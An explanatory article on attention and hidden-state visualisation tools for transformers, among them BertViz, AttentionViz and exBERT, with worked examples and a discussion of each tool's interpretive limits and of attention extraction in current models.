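# Attention and token-importance visualisation tools for transformer models, and their limits outside English classification

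## What do attention and token-importance tools read out of a transformer?

Attention and token-importance visualisation tools show what happens inside a transformer, the kind of neural network most current language models use. Some draw lines between words to show where the model carries information from one to another. Others shade each word by how much it counted towards the model's answer, or plot the model's internal representation of each word as a point on a map. Researchers use the pictures to trace a model's errors or look for bias.

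The transformer began as a machine-translation system. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built it around an operation called attention, which they suggested might make models easier to interpret. They printed a few attention patterns in an appendix and remarked that many seemed to follow the structure of the sentence. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Transformers* (2025) calls the design the standard architecture for large language models.

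Much of the work on these visualisations concerns BERT, a transformer that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018). BERT turns each piece of a text into a vector, a list of numbers, rather than writing new text. A small added layer can then use these vectors to classify or label things. Devlin and colleagues first trained BERT to fill in blanks. They picked 15% of the pieces of each text at random, hid most of them, and had the model predict the originals from the text on both sides. A second, much shorter round of training, called fine-tuning, fits the model and its added layer to one task. BERT's base version has 110 million parameters, far fewer than current chatbots, but people still use BERT widely. One English BERT model for finding names, shared online by the user dslim, had nearly two million downloads in a month.

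### From a sentence to tokens

BERT processes text in units called tokens, so a program called a tokeniser must first cut up a sentence such as "Sylvain is in Brooklyn." Each token is a whole word, a punctuation mark, or a piece of a word, which is called a subword. The example is shortened from one in *Fast tokenizers’ special powers*, a lesson from Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models and the software to run them.

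BERT's tokeniser has a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. The algorithm behind it, WordPiece, built that list by merging character sequences that turned up often in a large body of text, so common words have an entry of their own and rare words fall apart. "Brooklyn" survives whole. "Sylvain" becomes four subwords: S, ##yl, ##va and ##in, where the two hash signs mean that the piece continues a word. The subword ##in and the preposition "in" are separate vocabulary entries with separate vectors, however alike they look on a screen. (In many other languages such splitting is far more common, which causes trouble later on.)

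The tokeniser also adds two special tokens that correspond to no word at all. [CLS], short for classification, opens every input, and [SEP], short for separator, closes each sentence or text segment. The model therefore receives ten tokens for a sentence of four words and a full stop:

`[CLS] S ##yl ##va ##in is in Brooklyn . [SEP]`

BERT looks up a learned vector of 768 numbers for each token. It adds a vector for the token's position, because it would otherwise lose the order of the words, and another for whether the token belongs to the first or second text segment. The sums go into the first layer.

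### Layers and hidden states

The base version of BERT has twelve layers, stacked so that the output of one is the input of the next. Every layer takes in ten vectors, one for each token, and outputs ten more. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state, or in some papers a layer activation.

In a layer's attention step, each token's vector takes in information from the other tokens' vectors. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. The layer adds the result of each step to that step's input instead of replacing it, then rescales the sum. So the hidden state at "Brooklyn" keeps some information about "Brooklyn" while it picks up information about the rest of the sentence.

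A tool labels a position "in" at every layer because "in" was the input token there. By layer nine, the vector at that position may also hold a good deal of information about Sylvain and Brooklyn, so a line drawn to "in" at that layer shows attention to the whole mixture.

### The attention formula, worked by hand

An attention head is one of several attention computations that run side by side in a layer, each with its own learned weights. For every token, a head multiplies the incoming vector by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query of one token with the keys of all tokens to settle how much that token takes from each of them. The values are what it takes. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues, with all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V:

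Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of a query or key vector. QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key, found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. Softmax turns each row into positive shares that sum to 1 by raising e to the power of each number and dividing each result by the row's new total. These shares are the attention weights. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019), which presents the tool BertViz, and *DeformAr* (Younes, 2025), a doctoral thesis on finding names in Arabic and English, call them attention scores.

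Suppose each vector has only four numbers, so √d = 2, and the token "Brooklyn" has the query (1, 2, 0, 1) and attends to three other tokens. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

| Token | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by 2 | e to that power | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| is | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
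| . | (1, −1, 3, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

Each value in the last column is the value to its left divided by the sum of the second-to-last column, 11.11. "Brooklyn" gives two thirds of its attention to "in", so BertViz would draw a thick line between them.

Dividing by √d keeps the weights from becoming too lopsided. Without it, the three weights would be 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the effect is stronger in real models because their vectors are much longer. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. In BERT d is 64, so raw products would typically be around 8 in size, and a gap of 8 between two tokens' products gives one token about 3,000 times the weight of the other. Softmax hardly responds to small changes at such extremes, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this makes training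 difficult.

The arithmetic makes attention weights relative. Adding a fourth token whose scaled product is also 2 lowers the weight of "in" from 0.67 to 0.40, although nothing about "in" or "Brooklyn" has changed. In the actual model, the weights of "Brooklyn" spread over all ten tokens, including "Brooklyn" itself, the special tokens and every fragment of "Sylvain".

The other property concerns the V at the end of the formula, which most attention pictures leave out. "Brooklyn" receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its attention weight. If the values are (0.1, 0.1) for "in", (2, 0) for "is" and (0, 1) for the full stop, the head's output for "Brooklyn" is about (0.56, 0.16). Most of that output comes from "is", which contributes roughly five times as much as "in" even though its weight is little more than a third as large. A token with a thick line in an attention picture may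 therefore have little effect on the output.

BERT-base has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers. Each head works with vectors of 64 numbers, and the layer joins the twelve results and maps them back to 768. Each head has its own matrices, so it produces its own table of attention weights, ten by ten for the Brooklyn sentence. That makes 144 tables and 14,400 weights for a four-word sentence. The large version of BERT has 384 heads, and Vig gives these large numbers as a reason for building a tool that shows attention at several scales.

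### One decision for the text, or one for each token

The step after the last layer depends on the task. In text classification, the model makes one decision about the whole text, such as whether a review is favourable or a message is spam. Devlin and colleagues multiply the final hidden state of [CLS] by a matrix with one row of 768 weights per class. This gives one score per class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. [CLS] is the same token in every input, so anything its final vector holds about Sylvain or Brooklyn got there through attention, which makes the [CLS] row of an attention map a natural place to look. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in *Masked Language Models* that some classifiers instead average the final vectors of all tokens. In those classifiers, the [CLS] row has no such special position.

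In sequence labelling, the model gives every word its own label. The best-known example is named entity recognition (NER), which marks names such as those of people, places and organisations. The added layer works on each token's final hidden state separately, and the model makes one decision for each token it has to label.

Names can be several words long, so the labels must show where a name starts and stops. In BIO tagging, B marks the beginning of an entity, I marks a position inside one, and O marks anything outside. A suffix gives the entity's type.

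| Word | Tokens | BIO tag |
|---|---|---|
| Sylvain | S, ##yl, ##va, ##in | B-PER (a person begins) |
| is | is | O |
| in | in | O |
| Brooklyn | Brooklyn | B-LOC (a location begins) |
| . | . | O |

If Sylvain were in New York, "New" would get B-LOC and "York" I-LOC. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, by Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, uses an older variant for English and German data that became a standard test set. In that variant, B marks only the first word of an entity that directly follows another of the same type. Every other entity word gets I, so "Sylvain" would be I-PER. Anyone comparing pictures from two NER models should check which convention each one learnt, since the same correct answer can carry different labels.

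The table gives "Sylvain" one tag, but the model has four vectors for it, one per subword. Devlin and colleagues take the label from the first subword and ignore the others. On the longer original sentence, the model in the Hugging Face lesson labels all four as part of a person's name, each with a probability above 0.99. Subword labels may not always agree this well. In the model card for *bert-base-NER*, the popular model mentioned above, dslim warns that the model occasionally tags subwords as entities and that users may have to clean up the output.

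### Models that read from left to right

GPT and related models, which are behind chatbots, use the same attention formula, but each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The model sets the scaled products for all later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. In the worked example, the full stop comes after "Brooklyn", so its weight would drop from 0.09 to zero, and the weights for "in" and "is" would become 0.73 and 0.27. Half of the attention table is therefore empty on screen. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight there is always 1, whatever that token is.

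A left-to-right model predicts the next token at every position, which suits it to writing, but seeing only earlier tokens is a handicap for labelling. Jurafsky and Martin give two sentences that open with the word "Washington", one about a man born into slavery and one about a team that went up two games to one. The words that distinguish the person from the team all come after the name, so BERT can use them when it computes the vector for "Washington", but a left-to-right model can't.

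### Three quantities on the screen

The tools show attention weights, hidden states or importance scores. An importance score, also called an attribution, measures how much an input token contributed to a chosen output value, called the target. These quantities compare as follows for the ten tokens of the Brooklyn sentence in BERT-base.

| Quantity | Belongs to | Amount | Needs a target? |
|---|---|---|---|
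| Attention weight | a pair of tokens in one head | 14,400 weights | No |
| Hidden state | one token after one layer | 120 vectors of 768 numbers | No |
| Importance score | one input token and one target | 10 scores per target | Yes |

Running a transformer on a sentence produces attention weights and hidden states, even if the model is a BERT with no fine-tuning and no task. Importance scores require choosing a target value and then doing a further calculation, such as removing a token and measuring how much that value changes.

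For a spam filter, the target is usually the score of the class that the model picked. An NER model with four entity types has nine possible tags (a B and an I for each type, plus O), so the Brooklyn sentence produces 90 output scores, any of which could be the target. "Why did the model tag Brooklyn as a location?" and "Why did it tag Sylvain as a person?" need different sets of importance scores, and "in" may matter a lot for one and hardly at all for the other. The attention maps, however, are the same for both questions. The second question also requires a decision about subwords, because the target could be the score at S alone or some combination of the scores at all four pieces.

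## What does BertViz show about attention patterns?

BertViz is an open-source tool that draws a transformer's attention weights in a Python notebook. Jesse Vig released it in 2019, building on a program that Llion Jones had published two years earlier in Google's Tensor2Tensor library. Jones's program overlaid the attention patterns of all the heads in a layer. It was built for translation models, which have one stack of layers for the source sentence and another for the translation. Vig adapted it to BERT and to GPT-2, an early left-to-right model from OpenAI, and added two views.

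### The head view

The head view, which comes from Jones, lists the input tokens in two columns. A line from "Brooklyn" on the left to "in" on the right means that "Brooklyn" attends to "in", and a heavier line means a larger attention weight. The user picks a layer and one or more of its heads, each shown in its own colour. With all twelve heads of a BERT-base layer selected, the ten tokens of the Brooklyn sentence produce 1,200 lines, so the view has filters. Selecting one token hides the lines from all the others and shades the tokens it attends to. For sentence pairs, a menu can restrict the view to attention from the first sentence to the second, or to any other combination.

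BertViz makes the patterns in some attention heads easy to see. In one GPT-2 head, each word attended to the word before it. In another, attention was spread roughly evenly over all the earlier words except the first. Other heads linked items in a list, pairs of brackets, or verbs and their subjects. Vig reports similar patterns in some of these heads on other inputs, but gives no counts.

Vig's main example for this view concerns gender. He gave GPT-2 the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by either "She" or "He" to start the next sentence. After "She", the model generated a reply, "I'm not sure what you're talking about", which suggests that "She" is the nurse. After "He", it generated "asked her if she ever had a heart attack", which suggests that "He" is the doctor. Vig then found a head that appears to connect pronouns with the people they refer to. In that head,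 "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor".

Vig observed two continuations and the weights of one head on two nearly identical prompts. He suggested that the model may encode gender bias and that the tool could help people detect and control it. In an earlier version of the paper, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019), he went further, taking the result to suggest that the gender associated with words heavily influences the model. The later version sensibly drops that sentence. He did not switch the head off to see whether the continuations changed, so the head might produce the bias or only reflect an association that other parts of the model had already computed.

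### The model view

The model view shows every head at once as a grid of thumbnails, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. The tokens are too small to read, but the shape of each pattern is visible, and clicking a thumbnail enlarges it.

Vig's use case here is paraphrase detection, which means deciding whether two texts mean the same thing. He gave BERT the pair "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat lay on the rug" and scanned the grid for heads that connect the two sentences. These heads are easy to spot because their lines run from the top half of each column to the bottom half of the other, forming a cross-hatch. He picked out head 0 in layer 3 (BertViz counts from zero).

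Vig observed the cross-hatch pattern but only suggested that such heads would be highly relevant to paraphrase detection. The suggestion is reasonable, but the BERT model in his example had only general training. It had not been fine-tuned to judge paraphrases, so it made no paraphrase decision that the head could have influenced.

In the earlier version, Vig used the same grid on GPT-2 and noticed that many heads put all their attention on the first token. He called this null attention. This was an early observation of what researchers now call attention sinks.

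### The neuron view

The neuron view shows the attention calculation for one selected token in columns, from left to right. A "neuron" here is one number in a query or key vector. For the invented four-number vectors used earlier, where "Brooklyn" has the query (1, 2, 0, 1), the columns would hold the following.

| Token | Key | Query × key, number by number | Dot product | Softmax (attention weight) |
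|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.67 |
| is | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.24 |
| . | (1, −1, 3, 1) | (1, −2, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.09 |

The middle column makes this view useful because it shows how each number affects the attention weight. "In" and "is" match the query equally well on the second number, so "in" gets more weight only because of the first. The full stop matches the query on two other numbers, but a mismatch on the second number cancels them out. On screen, each vector is a strip of 64 coloured cells, blue for positive numbers and orange for negative ones, with stronger colour for larger magnitudes. The view does not show the value vectors, which Vig left for future work.

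Vig used the view to examine head 10 in layer 1 of GPT-2, where attention fades steadily with distance, like a context window without a fixed cutoff. He found that the query vectors of all tokens except the first were nearly the same, and that in a small number of neurons the product of query and key fell as the distance grew.

This is enough to produce the fading. If every token has the same query, a given key gets the same scaled dot product from all of them. If that product goes up by 0.5 with each token along the text, every token gives the most weight to itself, and each step back multiplies the weight by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

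Vig concluded from the similar queries that the weights are largely independent of the text's content. But the queries are only half of the calculation, and the keys could still vary with content. He also examined the head on only one short sentence. He suggested, but did not test, that changing the few neurons involved would let someone control how fast attention fades with distance, so that it reaches further in a scientific text than in a children's story.

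### Many inputs in one picture

BertViz shows one input at a time, so a user who wants to check whether a head does the same thing on 200 sentences has to look at 200 pictures. Doing this for all 384 heads of BERT-Large (24 layers of 16) would take 76,800 pictures. Viewing single examples also makes it easy to settle on a head that happens to show a clear pattern in one of them.

*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) plots queries and keys instead of attention weights. Each token becomes two points in a scatterplot, one for its query vector and one for its key vector, and tokens from all the sentences share the same plot. A standard projection method reduces each vector from 64 dimensions to two or three. A query should then lie close to the keys it matches. With 200 sentences, each head's plot has about 10,000 points, and a grid of 144 plots covers a model the size of BERT-base.

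Distance on its own is a poor guide to attention, because queries and keys can sit in separate regions or differ greatly in size. Yeh and colleagues make two adjustments that leave the attention weights as they were:

- They add the same vector to every key, so that the clouds of queries and keys have the same centre. For any one query this changes all the dot products by the same amount. Adding (3, 0, 0, 0) to the keys in the table above, for instance, turns 4, 2 and 0 into 7, 5 and 3. Softmax depends only on the differences, so the weights stay at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
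- They multiply all queries by a number c and divide all keys by it, which leaves every dot product unchanged. They choose the c that makes distance track the dot product best, with extra emphasis on nearby pairs.

To check the result, they computed the rank correlation between distance and dot product, where −1 would mean that closer pairs always have higher products. On sentences from Wikipedia, the average over heads was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2. Closeness is therefore a good proxy for attention in BERT and a rougher one in GPT-2. However, two points from different sentences can lie side by side although neither token ever attended to the other. Their closeness shows only that they would match if they appeared in the same sentence.

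The plots reveal regularities that would take a long time to find sentence by sentence. Several heads in layer 3 of BERT form spirals. Colouring one spiral by token position shows that it follows word order, and individual sentences confirm that each token in that head attends to the next one. Heads whose queries and keys overlap heavily tend to link a token to itself and to other copies of the same word. In GPT-2, the query vectors were smaller than the key vectors by 4.59 on average, whereas in BERT they were larger by 0.41. None of the researchers whom Yeh and colleagues interviewed could explain this difference.

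The evaluation consists of the team's own discoveries and those interviews, four of which were in the final round. One interviewee liked the spirals but distrusted the projection, which distorts distances, and asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" It helps that AttentionViz users can click from a point to a BertViz-style drawing of its sentence. The tool doesn't test whether the pattern matters to the model's output, and Yeh and colleagues describe it as exploratory. Preparing one set of 200 sentences also took about three hours on a data-centre graphics card, so the tool doesn't suit a quick look at a new text.

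### What BertViz supports in 2026

The head and model views in the current release, 1.4.1, work with most models from Hugging Face's Transformers library, according to *BertViz*, the tool's page on the Python Package Index (PyPI). These include BERT, GPT-2 and translation-style models such as T5 and BART, for which a menu switches between attention within the source text, within the output, and from output to source. The page's example for these models is an English sentence about a small elephant with its German translation. Other models work if the user can supply attention weights in the same format.

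The neuron view supports only BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT). It needs the query and key vectors, which the Transformers library does not return, so Vig modified each model's code. The view works only with these modified copies, which come with BertViz.

The documentation gives no maximum input length. Vig built the tool for short inputs, and long ones slow it down or, on Google's Colab notebook service, disconnect the session. Leaving out layers helps, as does leaving out heads in the model view.

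BertViz labels the lines with the tokeniser's tokens, so "Sylvain" takes up four rows in each column. The documentation describes no option for joining them into a word. A user can merge the corresponding rows and columns of the attention table before passing it to BertViz, but has to choose a rule for combining the weights. The documentation also cautions that attention weights do not necessarily explain a prediction, and refers readers who want an explanation to tools that compute importance scores.

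### Getting the weights out of a current model

BertViz can only draw attention weights that the model's software returns, and the fastest software no longer returns them. The straightforward way to compute attention, called "eager", builds the whole table of weights in memory. The Transformers library can then return one array per layer, containing a table for each head, in the format that Hugging Face's *Model outputs* describes. Faster methods such as FlashAttention process the table in small blocks and never hold all of it at once, so they have no complete table to return.

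Hugging Face's *Attention backends* lists the available attention methods. The library now defaults to SDPA, a PyTorch function that picks a fast method for the hardware. In 2024, when a user requested attention weights, the library gave a warning and switched to eager attention, according to the Hugging Face code change that added SDPA to BERT. The newer SDPA code logs a warning and returns an empty entry for each layer, so a notebook that used to work may have nothing to draw.

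The remedy is to load the model with two settings:

`output_attentions=True, attn_implementation="eager"`

BertViz's sample code tells the model to return its attention weights but doesn't select eager attention. Eager attention is slower and needs more memory, but it performs the same computation as the fast methods, so the visualisation still applies to the model when people run it with those. Eager attention is not about to disappear either. According to *Transformers v5*, Hugging Face's announcement of the latest major version of its Transformers library, the eager method stays in each model's own file while the fast ones move to a shared interface.

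People who modify models or write their own can run into two smaller problems. Version 5 collects the weights by attaching a listener to a named type of attention layer. If someone builds a model by hand with a replacement layer, the listener may be attached to the wrong type and collect nothing. Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs* gives the function that corrects this, which the usual loading command calls automatically. The second problem is that PyTorch's own attention layer returns weights by default but averages them over the heads unless the user turns averaging off, according to PyTorch's *MultiheadAttention* documentation. A weight of 0.9 in one head and 0.02 in each of the other eleven would average to 0.09, so a head like Vig's pronoun head would no longer be visible.

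Long inputs are harder to handle because the table of attention weights grows with the square of the input's length. For 128,000 tokens, a single head has about 16 billion weights, which fill 33 gigabytes even at two bytes each. One way to reduce this is to extract only the weights that matter. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, uses standard attention in the layers that connect the two and FlashAttention elsewhere.

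Another option is to stop reading individual tokens. *RRAttention* (2026), which presents a method for skipping parts of the attention table, includes heat maps for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The maps show bands along the diagonal, vertical stripes at particular tokens, and scattered dots. On a screen 2,000 pixels wide, each pixel of a 128,000-token map covers a square of 64 by 64 tokens.

It is risky to assume that an attention pattern seen in a short text carries over to a longer one, because this varies from head to head. *DAM* (2025) compares attention maps of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, at lengths from 32 to 256 tokens. One head had a clear sliding-window pattern at 64 tokens that was gone by 256. Other diagonal and vertical patterns were steady enough for the paper's method to extend them from short texts to long ones.

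Teachers can avoid extraction altogether by using prerecorded runs. *AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026) turns recorded runs of several open models, including Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, into animations that play in a web browser, with examples in five languages. It is meant to explain to laypeople how a language model works, so it doesn't replace BertViz for anyone who wants to examine particular attention heads.

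### Models with few attention maps

Many recent language models use the attention formula in only some layers. The rest use mechanisms that need less computation, often linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it at every token. These layers never compute a softmax over earlier tokens, so they have no attention weights to return.

Models commonly have three linear-attention layers for every ordinary attention layer. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists this ratio for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8. The smallest Qwen3.5 has 24 layers, and *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) counts only 6 with full attention, so BertViz could draw a quarter of the model. In Falcon-H1, which the same paper examines, every layer runs attention and a second mechanism side by side, so every layer has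 a map, but the map covers only one of the two routes by which information travels. The survey also lists Step-3.7-Flash, where three quarters of the attention layers are limited to a window of nearby tokens. Those layers have attention weights, but the weights outside the window are zero by design, whatever the text.

We can compute something like an attention map for the other layers. Suppose a memory keeps half of its old content at each step and adds the new token's value. After three tokens it holds a quarter of the first value, half of the second and all of the third. These shares, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, can fill a row of a table just as attention weights do. In real models the share that survives each step depends on the tokens, so the rows vary with the text. Unlike attention weights, these numbers can be negative and need not add up to 1, so a given shade or line thickness doesn't mean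 the same as it does in BertViz.

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) applies this idea to Mamba, a model without ordinary attention, and compares the resulting tables with those of a transformer of similar size. Judged by eye, the tables looked alike, and in both models the links between distant tokens appeared in the deeper layers. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) extends the method to two other designs, RWKV and Griffin, with similar results.

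BertViz can draw only the ordinary attention layers in a hybrid model, which can leave out the step that determined the pattern. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 12 such layers out of 48 and no position vectors. Its attention layers get information about word order only from the linear layers, so even a simple pattern like "attend to the previous word" would depend on layers that BertViz doesn't show. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) traces how hybrid models retrieve information from earlier in the text. Some linear layers first re-encode the identity of each token, and others then build the query that an attention layer uses to find the right one. BertViz can show which token the query matched, but not how the linear layers built the query.

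## What do exBERT and other tools show about layer activations?

BertViz shows how attention moves information between tokens, but not what the resulting hidden states contain. Hidden states, or layer activations, are hard to display because each is a list of 768 numbers, which nobody can read at a glance. For a given hidden state, exBERT finds similar ones in a text with grammatical labels. Other tools plot each hidden state as a point on a map, and some newer ones translate it into words.

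### exBERT's attention view

Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019) presented *exBERT*, a tool for examining attention and hidden states together. They argued that attention patterns can mislead people who do not know what the attended tokens' vectors contain. Their longer paper, *EXBERT* (2020), extends the case studies to GPT-2.

exBERT's attention view looks much like BertViz's head view, with the tokens in two columns and curved lines between them. The user chooses a layer and any set of heads, and exBERT draws their combined attention. Blue grids beside the columns break this attention down by head. Hovering over a token isolates its curves and lists the model's top predictions at that position.

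A switch hides special tokens such as [CLS] and [SEP], which often act as attention sinks, and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. Suppose "Brooklyn" gives 0.80 of its attention to [SEP], 0.15 to "in" and 0.05 to "is". With [SEP] hidden, the weights on "in" and "is" become 0.75 and 0.25. Rescaling makes faint patterns visible, but it also makes a head that gives little attention to the words in this sentence look as active as any other.

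With BERT and similar models, the user can also replace a token with [MASK], the special token used to hide words during BERT's training. The input vector for [MASK] contains no information about the missing word, so any information about it in later hidden states at that position must come from the rest of the sentence.

### Searching for similar hidden states

exBERT's main addition is the corpus search, which works in four steps.

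1. A language-processing program called spaCy labels every word of a reference text, for instance with its part of speech and its grammatical role.
2. The model processes the same text, and exBERT stores the hidden state of every token after every layer.
3. The user selects a token in a new sentence and a layer. exBERT finds the 50 stored hidden states from that layer that are most similar to the selected one and lists them in their original sentences.
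4. Histograms count the labels of the 50 matches, and also the labels of the tokens to which the matches give the most attention.

The similarity measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

The user can also search by attention head. exBERT takes each head's output at the selected token (64 numbers in BERT-base), scales it to length 1, and joins the results for all twelve heads into one vector. If the user chooses only some heads, exBERT sets the numbers for the others to zero, so the matches are tokens at which the chosen heads collected similar information.

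### From a picture to a hypothesis

Hoover and colleagues demonstrate the search on a sentence about a girl who goes to a local pub "to escape the din of her city". They mask "escape" and use *The Wizard of Oz* as the reference text.

In the 2020 paper, the matches at layer 1 are mostly punctuation and determiners (words such as "the"), which are very common in English. The masked position attends mostly to itself. At layer 6 the matches still have no clear link to verbs, but by layer 9 they are mainly verbs. The histograms therefore suggest the hypothesis that BERT identifies the missing word as a verb somewhere between layers 6 and 9.

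Searching by head shows the verb pattern several layers earlier. The 2019 paper gives more detail on this, for layer 5 (counting from zero).

| Search at layer 5 | What stands out among the matches |
|---|---|
| Hidden state of the masked token | A few verbs, no clear pattern |
| All heads together | Verbs; 18 of 50 show attention to a direct object |
| Heads 0, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 | Objects of prepositions |
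| Heads 6 and 9 | Direct objects, mixed with determiners |
| Head 3 alone | The root of the sentence, usually its main verb |
| Head 6 alone | Auxiliaries, which for spaCy include the "to" in "to escape" |

Heads 0, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 give the most attention to "din", the direct object of "escape", so an attention picture would suggest that these heads detect direct objects. The corpus search points to prepositions instead. Hoover and colleagues found no single head that detected direct objects and concluded that the pattern depends on a combination of heads.

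These results are best treated as hypotheses to test. In the 2019 paper, the masked word's hidden state already matches verbs at layer 6, but the 2020 paper finds no such link at that layer. Head 3 of layer 5 picks out the sentence root in the 2019 paper and auxiliaries in the 2020 paper. The two papers may use different versions of BERT or number the heads differently, but neither explains the change. Neither paper reports how many of 50 randomly chosen tokens would show attention to a direct object, so it is hard to tell how unusual a count of 18 is. Hoover and colleagues acknowledge that a few neighbours of one token may not show what a head does in general. They recommend using exBERT to narrow down hypotheses and then testing those statistically.

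Their GPT-2 example shows why it helps to look beyond attention. After "The man visited the nurse and told", the model gave "her" a probability of 90% and "him" 6%. With "doctor" in place of "nurse", "him" rose to 68% and "her" fell to 18%. Yet the attention patterns in the last three layers looked essentially the same for both sentences.

### What the reference text must contain

A search can test a hypothesis only if the text has the relevant labels. The "escape" example needs every word labelled with its part of speech to show the verb pattern, and with its grammatical role to show the direct objects. Studying names would require entity labels. Hoover and colleagues found a head in which "she" and "her" both attended strongly to "Kim", but they couldn't check whether the head links pronouns to the people they refer to, because their corpus did not record which words refer to the same person.

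The labels must also be aligned with the model's tokens. exBERT gives each subword the label of its whole word, so the four pieces of "Sylvain" would count as four proper nouns in a histogram. Special tokens have no grammatical labels, and the 2019 version leaves them out of the reference text.

Each model needs its own set of stored hidden states. For BERT-base, each token takes up about 37 kilobytes across the twelve layers, at four bytes per number. A text of 100,000 tokens needs 3.7 gigabytes, plus space for the head outputs.

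In their documentation for the *exBERT* software, Hoover and colleagues state that they developed it only for English and that corpus search supports no other language. The 2019 paper presents exBERT as applicable to other languages, and in principle it is, but many languages also lack large annotated texts. Unlike BertViz, the software cannot show attention between two input texts.

### How similarity can mislead

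Cosine similarity can depend almost entirely on one or two of the 768 numbers in a vector. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.99, but without the first number it would be 0. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found such "rogue dimensions" in the later layers of BERT, GPT-2 and two other models. When they removed one dimension from BERT's layer 11 and recalculated the similarities for 500,000 pairs of tokens, the new values explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones. In the earliest layers, removing a dimension made almost no difference.

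The rogue dimensions correlated strongly with punctuation and with a token's position in the text. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual dimensions to zero and found that the ones that dominated similarity were not the ones that changed the models' predictions most, although the mismatch was milder in BERT's last layer. A late-layer search may therefore return tokens only because their positions are similar. The remedy is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Hoover and colleagues do not describe doing this for exBERT.

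The choice of reference text also affects which patterns appear. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons, meaning single numbers in the final hidden state of [CLS]. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, while those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates. Across four collections of text, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

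Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried random directions, each an arbitrary mix of all 768 numbers. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 82% of these cases, compared with 80% for neurons and 14% for randomly chosen sets of sentences. Sentences that lie close together in BERT's vector space resemble each other anyway, so almost any direction leads to a group that looks meaningful. exBERT compares whole vectors rather than single neurons, but its users face a similar risk of reading too much into a pattern, especially when the reference text is a single children's novel. Repeating the search on a very different text is an easy way to check whether the pattern recurs.

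### Hidden states as points on a map

Projection views reduce each hidden-state vector to two numbers and plot it as a dot. Three common methods are principal component analysis (PCA), t-SNE and UMAP. PCA plots each vector's position along the two directions in which the vectors spread out most. t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep each vector's nearest neighbours close by, and they distort larger distances to do so.

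van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2020), in *VisBERT*, used PCA to follow BERT models as they answered questions about a text. They covered three datasets:

- SQuAD, with ordinary factual questions
- HotpotQA, where the answer requires combining several facts
- bAbI, a set of simple artificial puzzles

Each dot is a token, coloured by whether it belongs to the question, the predicted answer, a sentence needed for the answer, or the rest of the text. A slider moves through the layers.

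van Aken and colleagues describe four phases. Tokens first group by topic, then by their relations in the text, such as a person and that person's attributes. In the third quarter of the layers, the question's tokens move next to the facts needed to answer it. In the last layers, the answer's tokens separate from everything else. When the model gave a wrong answer of the right type, the question had often joined up with the wrong fact in the third phase, which could help someone to trace an error.

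The phases are a plausible reading of the maps, but van Aken and colleagues do not report how often they appear. VisBERT also displays its estimate of the current phase beside the slider, which may encourage users to see that phase in the map. Because VisBERT fits PCA separately for each text and layer, each map has different axes. Users can follow which tokens group together, but a dot's movement from left to right between layers has no meaning.

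InterpreT, from Intel, uses t-SNE and again makes a separate map for each layer. Lal, Ma and colleagues (2021) first applied it to models that find aspect terms, the things that a review comments on, such as "chocolate cake" in "The chocolate cake was incredible". They trained two models on laptop reviews, one with extra grammatical information, and tested both on restaurant reviews. The model with the extra information had an F1 score (which combines missed terms and false alarms) of 0.51, against 0.43 for the ordinary model. Laptop and restaurant terms formed separate regions on the ordinary model's map, but some restaurant terms had moved into the laptop region on the other model's map, and that model did well on those terms.

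In their second case, which tests pronouns, Fred watches TV while George goes shopping, and the text continues with either "After an hour he got back" or "After an hour he got up". With "back", the model correctly linked "he" to George only, and on the map "he" lay almost on top of "George". With "up", the model wrongly linked "he" to both men, and the map matched this mistake, as "Fred" moved closer to "he" while "George" stayed close.

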